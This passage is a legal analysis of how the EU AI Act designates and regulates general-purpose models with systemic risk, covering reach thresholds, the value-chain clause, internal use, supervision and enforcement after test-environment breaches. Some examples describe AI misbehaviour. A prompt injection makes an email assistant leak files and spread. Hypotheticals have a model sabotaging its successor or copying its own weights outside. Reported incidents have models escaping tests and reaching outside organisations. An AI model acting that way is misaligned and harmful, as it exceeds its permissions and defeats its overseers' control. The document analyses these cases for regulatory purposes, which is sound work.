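The model is almost certainly general-purpose, because it generates text and its training compute is 60 times the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23 operations. That compute is 40% below the systemic-risk threshold, so the company doesn't have to notify the Commission. It does have to keep track of further training compute, because the Guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model. Slightly more than 4 × 10^24 further operations would take the model over the threshold, without the Commission having to designate it.

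The company's reach is four times the threshold for the presumption in point (f). It might object that only 6,000 of its customers have switched the assistant on. That would be a good objection under the Digital Markets Act, which counts active users, but probably not under Annex XIII, where the test is whether the model has been "made available". The AI Act uses almost the same words for supplying a model for distribution or use. If the customers have 50 registered employees each, the model also has 2 million end-users for point (g). The annex sets no threshold for end-users, but 2 million is about 4% of the figure in the two platform laws.

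Whether the Commission should designate the model depends on what the assistant does. If the assistant only drafts letters and summarises documents, and the model's benchmark scores match those of a frontier model from two years ago, the case for designation rests almost entirely on reach. Other companies' older models would make much the same mistakes. A designation on those facts would be easy to challenge.

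Now suppose the company lets the assistant read incoming mail, open files, send messages and run scripts without approval. An attacker hides instructions in an email. The assistant follows them, copies some files to the attacker and forwards the email to everyone in the address book, where other copies of the assistant do the same. Forty thousand businesses would share this weakness, and the Commission could rely on points (e) and (f) together. But a weaker model might be even easier to fool, so the Commission would still have to show that this model's ability to carry out the later steps makes the attack significantly worse. If tests with those tools showed that, the case for designation would be fairly strong at 6 × 10^24 operations.

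If the software company instead bought the model from another developer, that developer may have made only one sale. But the criterion in point (f) is whether the *model* has been made available to 10,000 businesses, and it doesn't specify by whom, so the software company's customers arguably count. The designation would then impose duties on the developer because of the software company's tools and customers. The software company would have no duties under Article 55 unless it had retrained the model heavily enough to become a provider.

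### Counting users that nobody registers

Even a Commission that wanted to rely on reach would struggle to measure it, and the difficulties don't all push in the same direction.

The word "registered" works badly for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters without registering with the developer. The official count could be zero for a model that half of Europe's software companies use. Download figures are a poor substitute. A company that downloads a copy every night for automated tests produces 365 downloads a year, while a supplier that builds the model into a product for 40,000 businesses may produce one. Copies also circulate on other sites and in compressed versions under other names. This undercounting matters because open-source release doesn't exempt the developer of a systemic-risk model from its duties, and the developer has little control over the model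 once the parameters are out. The Commission could still try to establish high impact from surveys or from the products that contain the model, but it couldn't rely on the presumption.

The phrase "made available" has the opposite effect for models in a large cloud service's catalogue. If the service has 100,000 business accounts in the EU and offers 50 models, then on a literal reading it has made each model available to 100,000 registered business users, even if no customer has ever used it. Almost every hosted model would pass the test, so the Commission could learn nothing about reach from it.

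Other companies' products add a problem of double counting. Here is an invented case for one model:

| How EU businesses get the model | Number of businesses |
|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | 2,000 |
| Through a cloud service | 9,000 |
| Inside another company's office software | 5,000 |
| Total of the three lists | 16,000 |
| Different businesses, if 3,000 appear on two lists | 13,000 |

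The developer sees 2,000 and believes it is far below the threshold. The true figure is 13,000, but only someone with all three customer lists could work it out. The companies that hold the lists have little reason to share them, though the AI Office could ask for them. Overlap is a bigger problem for the end-users in point (g), because one person may use the same model through a search engine at home and two programs at work.

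Point (g) also omits details that the two platform laws specify. It sets no period, so it isn't clear whether someone who registered in 2024 and never came back still counts. It doesn't limit the count to users in the Union. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, so their users should presumably be counted together. A short delegated act could settle most of this.

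### The case for designating ESM3

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 should be designated a systemic-risk model, although it has few of the usual signs of wide reach. ESM3 is a protein model made by EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so users can design new proteins and test thousands of variants on a computer. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

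To judge the danger, the paper uses a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from intending an attack to releasing a biological agent. It finds that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. The team based these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. The paper also cites researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

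The legal argument rests on points (d) and (e) of the annex. Point (d) gives "biological sequences" as an example of inputs and outputs, which suggests that legislators had models of this kind in mind, and ESM3 is a leading one. The reference to thresholds for each modality also supports the argument, because it would allow the Commission to compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots. The phrase "biological sequences" isn't conclusive, though, because it could equally refer to a large language model that also reads genetic code, in which case it would have a purpose without covering ESM3.

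The main obstacle is that a model must first be general-purpose to be designated as a systemic-risk model. The paper concludes that ESM3 fails the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models because it doesn't work in human language, and that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it at present.

The smallest version may also fail on compute. The paper gives its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, on 771 billion tokens (units of data). A common estimate for models of this type is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and one pass over the data. The small version would need about 165 passes to reach the published figure, while the version with 98 billion parameters would need between two and three. The figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the large version. So the small one, which the paper concentrates on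 because criminals could run it themselves, is probably below 10^23 too.

The argument is harder but still possible, because the Guidelines allow exceptions to their rule of thumb. A model that misses it is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 of the Act associates generality with models that have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, and even the small ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But the Commission would have to accept that designing a protein, predicting its structure and annotating its function are distinct tasks and not variations on one. That would be difficult because its own examples put models trained specifically for physical systems out of scope.

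Qureshi and colleagues consider designation under Article 51(1)(b) the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with revised Guidelines. They also propose amending the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose before it can count as a systemic-risk model, and using other laws, such as the EU's export controls on goods and software with military uses. They expect a designated provider to respond mainly by restricting who can use the model. EvolutionaryScale could do that for the two larger versions, which it already offers only through an API. It could stop offering the smallest version for download, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

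## What "propagated at scale across the value chain" requires

The provider of a systemic-risk model still has to decide which of the model's many possible harms to assess. That depends on Article 3(65), which ends with the condition "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". If those words are a strict test, a provider could leave out a grave risk because it wouldn't spread in the way they require. If they oblige the provider to trace how harm could spread, it may also have to find out who uses its model and in which products.

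### The parts of the definition

The risk that criminals use a frontier model to find security flaws in hospital software is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" if weaker models are significantly worse at finding such flaws. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of either reach or negative effects on interests such as public health. Either is enough, so attacks on hospitals can qualify even if few people use the model.

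Hacker and colleagues argue that economic damage is not the only kind that counts as an impact on the Union market, because the definition lets harm to fundamental rights cause the impact, and they regard those rights as part of the legal order that makes up that market. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. On this view, there may be no real difference between a large risk to society and a risk to the market.

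The Act does not define "value chain". CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes three layers: providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems, and deployers or other operators. The Act counts end-users when it measures reach, so it would be odd to leave people who use a chatbot at home out of the chain, though a strict reading could do so because deployers are only those who use AI systems professionally. The chain can also lie within one company, because Article 3(68) treats a company that builds its own model into its own system as a downstream provider.

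### What has to spread

In English, the final clause of the definition could describe the risk, the negative effects or the impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues treat spread as a property of the risk and as one of three cumulative conditions. But they misquote the definition by adding an "and" before the final clause, which makes their reading look more natural than it is. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) attaches the clause to the harms and paraphrases it as saying they can spread "rapidly", although the Act mentions only scale. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) writes of risks that can spread through the whole AI ecosystem and so amplify their impact, which sounds more like a description than a test.

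The German version, reproduced in Ukrow's (2025) legal commentary *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, is clearer. The German word for "risk" is singular, but the verb in the final clause is plural, so the risk can't be what spreads. The nearest plural noun is *Auswirkungen*, the impact on the market. The word for negative effects is also plural, but it comes earlier. All official versions of an EU law have equal force, so the German text isn't decisive, but the Court of Justice compares versions when one is ambiguous.

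Suppose a model could help a saboteur shut down one large port. If the risk has to spread, the test is easy to meet, because any product built on the model might give the same help. If the effects have to spread, damage at the port must lead to harm elsewhere. If the impact on the market has to spread, late deliveries across the Union might be enough, but only if "value chain" includes ordinary supply chains. The text gives that meaning slight support, because the heading of Article 25 refers to the "AI value chain" while the definition omits "AI". Still, the chain of AI companies is the more natural meaning in a chapter about AI models, and Carey adopts it, as do Hacker and colleagues.

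On any of these readings, the clause requires only that spread is possible. Article 3(63) already defines a general-purpose model partly by whether companies can build it into a variety of downstream systems, so almost any harm that stems from the model itself could spread to other products. The clause excludes harm that wouldn't follow the model into those products. If a travel company connects its booking assistant to the wrong database, its customers lose their rooms, but other products built on the same model don't inherit the fault. If hidden text on a web page can make the model ignore its instructions, however, every assistant built on it may inherit that weakness. This is probably the most sensible test, because it gives the clause some effect without excluding the risks that legislators plainly had in mind.

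### Essential spread and contributing reach

Appendix 1.2 of the *Code of Practice* agrees with the German text. It lists a significant impact on the Union market among the essential characteristics of systemic risk, and requires that "said impact" can spread at scale across the value chain. The risk growing with the model's reach is only a contributing characteristic, as is "asymmetric impact", meaning that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

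Spread is different from reach. A model with 2 million users across 300 companies' products has less reach than one with 50 million users in its developer's own chatbot, but a fault in it would affect many more products along the value chain. Under the Code, the provider of either model must consider whether the impact could spread, while the number of users only adds weight to the case that a risk is systemic. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives reach a larger role. It proposes a way to measure reach and treats bias as a risk that becomes systemic through wide use, whether or not the model's capabilities are at the frontier. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

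The spread test matters mainly for risks outside the four compulsory ones, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and even there it may exclude little. Hacker and colleagues call spread a condition, but they conclude that discrimination and environmental damage are systemic after examining only specificity and market impact. Leaving out the spread test makes no difference for discrimination, because a model's bias easily passes into products. It could matter for environmental damage, because the emissions from training a model occur before any product exists and don't spread with the model. The energy needed to run the model, however, grows with every product built on it.

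### Copying, mass use and cascades

The clause fits best when one flaw is copied into every product built on a model. Suppose five employers screen job applicants with different tools, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, all five tools would reject about 10 of every million good applicants (0.1^5). If the tools run on the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, all five would reject about 100,000. The number for real tools that share a model would fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and data differ.

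Hacker and colleagues call this a monoculture effect and give hiring, lending and content moderation as examples. Bias that spreads this way clearly meets the final clause, but it is harder to say whether it is specific to advanced models. The research they review is mixed. Training can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models.

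Harm can also spread because many people use the same tool or pass on what it produces. On the social network X, xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Everyone who made such an image was using a product built on the model, so the harm spread along the value chain, although a strict reader might object that one product is not the whole chain. When users shared the images, the harm spread through the platform without further use of the model. Hacker and colleagues call the first kind of spread, into products built on a model, "vertical" and the second, among a platform's users, "horizontal". The AI Act's clause covers only vertical spread. It would therefore not cover the spread of malicious software that a criminal writes with a model's help and sells to a thousand others, because the buyers never use the model.

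In a cascade, a failure passes from one system to the next. For example, a coding agent might publish a faulty update to shared software, and agents at three other companies might install it and build the fault into their own updates. If every affected system passes the fault to three new ones, 363 further systems have it after five rounds. If checks stop three-quarters of these transfers, each affected system passes the fault to 0.75 others on average, and it reaches only about three further systems before it stops spreading. The connections and checks between systems therefore matter more than how many people use any one model.

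The clause covers this case only partly. If all the agents run on one model, they may share the weakness that made them accept the faulty update, and that weakness is present wherever the model is used. If they run on different companies' models, the failure passes from one value chain into others, but the definition refers to "the value chain" in the singular. The European Commission's page on Recital 110 includes the risk that an event sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That supports counting cascades, but the Code lists chain reactions only as a contributing characteristic. A cascade across several companies' models could therefore have that characteristic and still not clearly meet the essential one.

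### One attacker, one use

Suppose one person asks a model for help with a pathogen once, nobody else misuses the model, and 50,000 people die. The developer's lawyer could argue that the risk wasn't systemic, because the disease spread through the population and nothing spread along the value chain.

The argument is weak, mainly because the clause is about what *can* happen. Before the attack, other users of the same model in other products could have obtained the same help. Recital 110 also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways a model can lower the barriers to making weapons. If one successful attacker were too few, the definition would exclude some of the recital's clearest examples. Palumbo adds that, unlike a platform, a model can pose systemic risk even if its provider has few customers, because capabilities also count under the Act.

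The Code settles this question for its signatories. Qureshi and colleagues read its appendices as placing these weapons at the core of systemic risk, and the phrase "asymmetric impact" describes the lone attacker almost exactly. A company outside the Code could still raise the argument, because the Act's definitions prevail under the Code's glossary. The argument would be strongest for a model that only three vetted laboratories could use, with no prospect of wider release. Even then, someone might steal the model's parameters and build other products on them.

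A separate objection is that such an attack is unlikely. The Act's definition of risk doesn't say how to combine the probability of harm with its severity. If a provider multiplies them, a one-in-10,000 chance of 50,000 deaths counts the same as five certain deaths. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would not treat the two as equal. The paper's argument concerns the Act's risk levels for AI systems, but the same definition of risk applies to models.

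### Harm inside the developer's own premises

Now suppose that a developer uses a new model only for its own research and the model does something harmful there. Whether the model duties apply to such use at all is a separate question. If they do, the final clause leads to different results depending on what happens next:

- The model wrecks the cooling in a data centre and injures two technicians. This is a serious accident, but it probably isn't systemic, unless the same behaviour could appear in the model's other uses.
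- The model tampers with the training of its successor and hides a flaw in it. The company then sells the successor to thousands of businesses. The harm begins on the premises and spreads down the value chain, so the clause covers it.
- The model copies its own parameters to outside computers and goes on operating there. The harm spreads, but not through any customer or product, so it fits the words of the clause badly.

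The last example would be strange to exclude, because Recital 110 mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and states that systemic risks can arise along the model's entire lifecycle. The Code also lists the example under loss of control. To exclude it, a company would have to argue that the most alarming risk on the list isn't systemic because no distributor was involved. A court could answer that the model can be integrated into other systems wherever its copies end up.

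### What the Act took from finance and platform law

EU law first used the term "systemic risk" in financial regulation. The 2010 regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Carey quotes a well-known academic definition by Kaufman and Scott, which describes the breakdown of an entire system, with its parts moving together as evidence. The bank runs of the 1930s fit both definitions because local failures set off others across the financial system.

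The AI Act kept the internal market and the idea of potential harm, but replaced the requirement that a particular system be at risk with a list of interests that ends with "the society as a whole". Carey argues that systemic risk in finance arises inside a network of institutions, whereas the AI Act also covers risks from a model's contact with society. Hacker and colleagues see less of a contrast, because the initial shock in finance can also come from outside.

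The list looks closer to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, among other things. The AI Act uses nearly the same phrase. But the Digital Services Act sets out four categories of risk without defining systemic risk, and it applies whether or not a service's technology is advanced. The AI Act added the link to the most advanced capabilities and replaced spread among users with spread along the value chain.

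Applied to the same harms, the three laws give different results:

| How the harm spreads | Financial regulation | Digital Services Act | Final clause of Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw in many products | Only if it could disrupt the financial system, for example through lenders that all misjudge the same borrowers | Only on very large platforms and search engines | Covered |
| Many people use one tool | Not normally | Covered if the tool is part of a very large platform | Probably covered |
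| Users share one harmful output | Not normally | Covered on very large platforms | Doubtful |
| A failure passes between systems | The central case | Only where it runs through a very large platform | Covered within one model's value chain, doubtful beyond it |

Palumbo distinguishes between risks *from* a system, such as a widely used model, and risks *to* a system, such as public debate or health care, and concludes that both laws cover both kinds. Palumbo argues that if a risk were systemic merely because it came from a technical system, there would have been no reason to create a new category. That is a good reason not to give the value chain too much weight, since it describes how harm spreads but not how badly it damages society.

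The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a model is part of a very large platform, as with Grok on X. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that complies with the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the platform assesses its recommendation algorithms and the model together. Otherwise, the model's makers might test how readily it produces a harmful image while the platform studies how posts spread, and neither would learn how many people are likely to see the image.

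### Whether a provider must map downstream use

A provider has to assess systemic risks at the level of the Union, and it can hardly do that without knowing where their effects would fall. Suppose two equally capable models each have 500 business customers, but one model's customers are mostly online shops and the other's are companies that write software for power grids. The same security flaw in both models would have very different consequences, and the providers could learn this only by studying downstream use. The definition's final clause strengthens the argument because it makes the path of the harm part of what "systemic" means, so a provider that knew nothing about that path would not be assessing everything the definition covers.

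On the other side, Article 3 defines terms and imposes no duties. A provider can usually conclude that harm "can" spread because its model is general-purpose, and it doesn't need to identify a single customer to do so. Where legislators wanted information to move along the value chain, they wrote a rule for it. Article 53 requires model providers to give information to downstream providers, but no matching rule applies in the other direction. A complete map of the value chain would also be out of date within weeks, and the developer of a model that anyone can download could never make one.

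The objections are good reasons not to make providers list every customer, but they don't rule out requiring providers to understand the main routes by which a risk could spread. How much a provider needs to know depends on what it wants to conclude. If it accepts that a risk can spread, it can classify the risk as systemic without mapping its value chain, and needs only a rough idea of the sectors and kinds of product involved to judge how serious the harm could be. If it wants to exclude a risk because the harm would stay within one product, it needs facts about that product and about others built on the same model. Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so the AI Office could ask to see those facts.

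## When a provider's own products and internal use bring model duties

Only "providers" have duties under Chapter V, and a company becomes the provider of a model by putting it on the EU market. Some developers never offer the model itself, but sell a chatbot or a coding assistant, or use the model only in-house to run the business. Whether they have to assess systemic risk depends on what counts as putting a model on the market. That also affects how far the Act applies to a developer's work before release, a question that became urgent after two incidents in the summer of 2026.

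### What counts as putting a model on the market

Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. This applies even if the company doesn't charge for it, as with a free chatbot. A university that posts a small model for other researchers might fall outside the rule because it isn't acting commercially.

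Recital 97 lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. The European Commission's Guidelines give nine examples. In six, other people get the model itself or direct access to it, for instance through a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own servers. In two, the public gets only a product, either a chatbot on a website or an app from an app store. In the remaining example, the company keeps the model in-house and uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission still wants a case-by-case assessment.

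A provider places a model on the market only once, when it first supplies it, because the Commission treats the provider's later versions as the same model. If a company launches a model inside a phone app in March and opens an API in September, it places the model on the market in March. The API doesn't start a new set of duties, but it matters for the risk assessment because other companies can then use the model without the app's safeguards.

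A developer outside the EU can also have duties for a model that reaches the EU through another company's product. Suppose the developer sells its model to a second company outside the EU, which builds a product and sells it in Germany. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the day the product arrives, and the developer to be its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU. If the second company then sells the product there anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

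### A company that sells only a product

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses it only in its own voice assistant for phones. The model counts as on the market even though nobody else can use it directly, because Recital 97 covers models that companies build into their own products. The company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It also needs an authorised representative in the Union before the launch.

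Without the rule, a company could offer a frontier model to 100 million people and avoid the duties in Chapter V by never opening an API.

The duty to inform companies that build on the model does shrink to almost nothing, because this company is its own downstream provider.

The open-source exemptions do not apply, because the parameters are secret and the model has systemic risk. Even a smaller model would not qualify if its developer hosted it only on its own website and charged for access or showed users paid ads, which the Commission regards as making money from the model.

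A company that commissions a model from a laboratory and launches it under its own name is the provider, even though it didn't train the model. It would then have to assess the model's tendencies, so it would be wise to have the contract guarantee it access to the laboratory's test results and training records.

The assistant is also an AI system, so the company has system duties on top of its model duties. The two sets can treat the same harm quite differently, for example when it comes from an image generator. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images because their suppliers haven't taken reasonable safety measures. According to a recital, a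 supplier who keeps control of the system, for example through a web interface, might be expected to track misuse.

Under the model duties, the company might not have to treat this harm as a systemic risk, because much weaker models already produce such images. It could therefore comply with Article 55 and still break the ban. Only the model duties, not the ban, address a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The work can overlap, though, because signatories of the Code must monitor their models inside their own systems and could use the same logs to look for both kinds of misuse.

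### Models that never leave the company

Under Recital 97, the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The Guidelines treat the model as placed on the market if the internal processes are essential for such a product or service, or if they affect people's rights.

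This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(10), which requires someone to *supply* the model, because a company that uses its own model supplies it to nobody. The Commission could answer that an AI system goes "into service" when a company builds it for its own use, and that Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as on the market. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a recital, not an article, to connect the system's status to the model's.

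Here is how the rule might apply to a company that has trained its own general-purpose model. The cases are invented, and only the last column involves judgement about what the Commission would accept:

| Internal use | Is the model on the market? |
|---|---|
| Drafting minutes of staff meetings | Probably not |
| Ranking job applicants in the EU | Yes, because it affects their rights |
| Deciding which insurance claims to pay | Yes, on both grounds |
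| Checking a chatbot's answers before users see them | Probably, if the company wouldn't run the chatbot without the check |
| Writing code for the company's products | Depends on what "essential" means |

The last row matters most for AI developers. If engineers could write the code without the model, only more slowly, the company can argue that the model is useful but not essential. That argument weakens if the company comes to depend on the model to maintain the product. A model could therefore enter the market gradually, with no clear date of entry, even though the provider's duties depend on that date.

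The condition about rights could remove most of the exception. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so even a model that summarises customers' emails arguably affects people's rights. The Commission hasn't read the condition that broadly, and on a sensible reading the test would be whether the model influences how the company treats someone.

Recital 97 also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could cause. This sentence comes straight after the exception for internal use, which suggests that the exception doesn't cover these models. On this reading, a developer that used an unreleased model with systemic risk to build its successor would have to assess the risk that the model might sabotage the successor.

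A developer could object that the sentence refers to "relevant" obligations, meaning those that apply in any case, and that a company that hasn't put a model on the market isn't a provider under Article 3. The European Commission's General FAQ gives this objection some support, because it says the duty to notify applies to systemic-risk models that are "to be placed on the EU market". The sentence would also be an odd place for legislators to regulate models that never leave the laboratory.

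### Who supervises a product built on its maker's own model

The AI Office supervises the model duties whatever product the model is in. Article 75, which the 2026 amendments rewrote, determines who supervises the product itself. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new division of supervision took effect on 2 August, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

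The old Article 75 already gave the Office power over systems whose provider had also developed the model. The new text makes this power exclusive and extends it to companies in the same group. Without that extension, a group could have chosen its supervisor by developing the model in one subsidiary and the system in another. The rule on very large online platforms and search engines applies regardless of who developed the model.

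But the new text also takes some products away from the Office. AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, describes several of them from the point of view of Slovenia's communications regulator. They include AI systems related to products under EU safety law, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide. The adopted text adds systems for critical infrastructure. The results look like this:

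| Product | Who supervises the product |
|---|---|
| Chatbot on its maker's own model | AI Office |
| Coding assistant on a sister company's model | AI Office |
| Assistant inside a very large online platform, on any company's model | AI Office |
| Medical device on its maker's own model | National authority |
| Safety software for a power grid, on its maker's own model | National authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring tool on the bank's own model | National authority |
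| Booking assistant on an unrelated company's model | National authority |

The exceptions apply only to the rule about products and models from the same provider or group, not to the rule about large platforms. If a model maker added a medical device to its own very large search engine, the wording would put the device back under the AI Office, which legislators may not have wanted.

ChatGPT meets both rules, because OpenAI makes the model and the service is now a very large online search engine. For such systems, the amending law makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act. However, officials may use information from proceedings under one law in proceedings under the other only if the company agrees.

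Customers who use a product remain under national supervision unless they belong to the same group as the provider. For example, if a school gives its pupils a chatbot, the national authority supervises the school. A national authority that suspects the provider of a breach can ask the Office to assess the matter, giving its reasons. The Office then has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not. The Office must also notify the national authority before it takes a product off that country's market.

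The new articles give the Office stronger powers over systems than it has over models. For systems, it can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The European Commission's list of powers over model providers, on the AI Act Service Desk, doesn't include inspecting premises. The Office can also impose penalties on a system provider of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

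The AI Office's power to inspect AI systems matters for companies that sell products built on their own models. The Office may use information from its investigations of systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Because the model duties are in the same Act, on the wording, evidence from inspecting a chatbot could support a case about the model inside it. The Office would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and inspection would be of limited use if the relevant records were in California. Still, a company that sold only API access to its model would not be exposed in this way.

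### Two breaches during testing

Events in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how much of this applies before release. OpenAI disclosed in July that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had first broken out of a test environment. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both disclosures.

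The Commission usually starts with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office discusses a provider's practices without using formal powers. The Commission says it may use those powers if dialogue isn't enough. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Commission sent several AI companies requests for information in late August about how they reduce risk and comply with the rules.

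On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, opened it. She told the experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One subject was security, including whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of. In an interview reported the same day, she said that Europe was "well equipped" because the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models".

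In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. She said its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name any companies, but on the same day Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had found the documents insufficient.

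The Commission itself named the two companies in November. Its account of the panel's next meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, describes requests on the loss-of-control incidents, with questions that the panel had helped to write. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. These questions would suit a case about inadequate risk assessment better than a case about one hacked company. The incident requests also seem to have been separate from the general round in August, because the panel contributed to them after its October meeting.

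Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson's more cautious answer, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can send a request just to find out whether the law applies, so a request is not an accusation.

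### Whether the research exemption covers a model under test

The companies' obvious defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models from the Act before they go on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release. So a new model in a laboratory isn't yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, and its developer isn't yet its provider. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act for this reason. A court would also hesitate to approve a large fine for conduct that the Act appears to exempt expressly.

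The Commission has several arguments that a provider's duties can begin before a model's release. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. Under Recital 114, providers should take measures along the model's entire lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. The duty to notify can also arise before training has finished. People interviewed by Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

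None of these replies fully answers Article 2(8). A bad training choice can cause harm later, so risks can "stem from" development even if the Act doesn't regulate the training itself. Recital 114 and the Guidelines can't override an article of the Act. The duty to notify is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8), but a duty to tell the Commission about a model is much narrower than a duty to control every experiment on it.

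The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into an actual company is acting in the real world, but the escape is an accident rather than a trial. The case against applying the exclusion would be stronger if the provider had deliberately connected the test to the open internet.

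Both sets of provisions can have some effect if the exemption protects the experiment itself but ends once the company releases the model. The company would then have to show that it had assessed the risks that came to light during development. If a model broke out of a test in June and went on sale in October, for example, its developer would have to include the escape in its assessment. Recital 97 supports this reading, because it makes the exception for research "without prejudice" to the duty to comply once the model goes on the market. The drawback is that a model too dangerous to release would remain outside the duties for as long as its developer only experimented on it.

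Recital 97 also limits the exemption to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If a developer tests an unreleased model but also uses it to run customer support, the rule on internal use applies instead.

### If the model was already on sale

The defence is much weaker if the model was already on the market when the company tested it. Article 2(8) covers only activity before release, and once a model is released, its provider must continuously assess and mitigate the model's risks. Cases are harder when a company is still developing a model that it already sells.

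| What the company was testing | Does the research exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| A model on sale, in its released form | No |
| A model on sale, inside an unreleased agent | To the agent, but not to the model |
| An unreleased version from the same main training run as a model on sale | No, on the Commission's reading |
| A model from a new main training run, not yet released | Contested |

In the second row, the agent is a separate AI system that hasn't reached the market, so the company doesn't yet have system duties for it, although the model inside it is on the market. Testing a released model as an agent is a sensible way to learn how new tools change its risk, but the company has to contain the test.

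The third row depends on the Commission's broad definition of a model. A company could argue that an unreleased version has never been on the market and so is still under development. But under the same definition, companies don't have to notify and document each version as a new model. A developer that had relied on the definition for this reason would have trouble rejecting it after an accident.

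Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the duties would not yet cover a breach during a 2026 test of such a model. A later version from the same training run might have the same deadline if the Commission applies its own definition consistently.

The duties had applied to newer models for almost a year when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July 2026, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and the Commission promised signatories leniency for that first year, so OpenAI can argue that its breach is covered. That argument would be harder to make for anything either company failed to do afterwards, such as reassessing a model on sale in light of what the test had revealed.

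## What falls between model duties and system duties

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so it has the facts about both. When one company makes the model and another builds the product, each knows only its own part and has to ask the other about the rest. The AI Act requires model providers to give information to the companies that build on their models. It requires those companies to give much less information back, and for most products it doesn't require anyone to assess the model and product together.

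### What a builder can ask for

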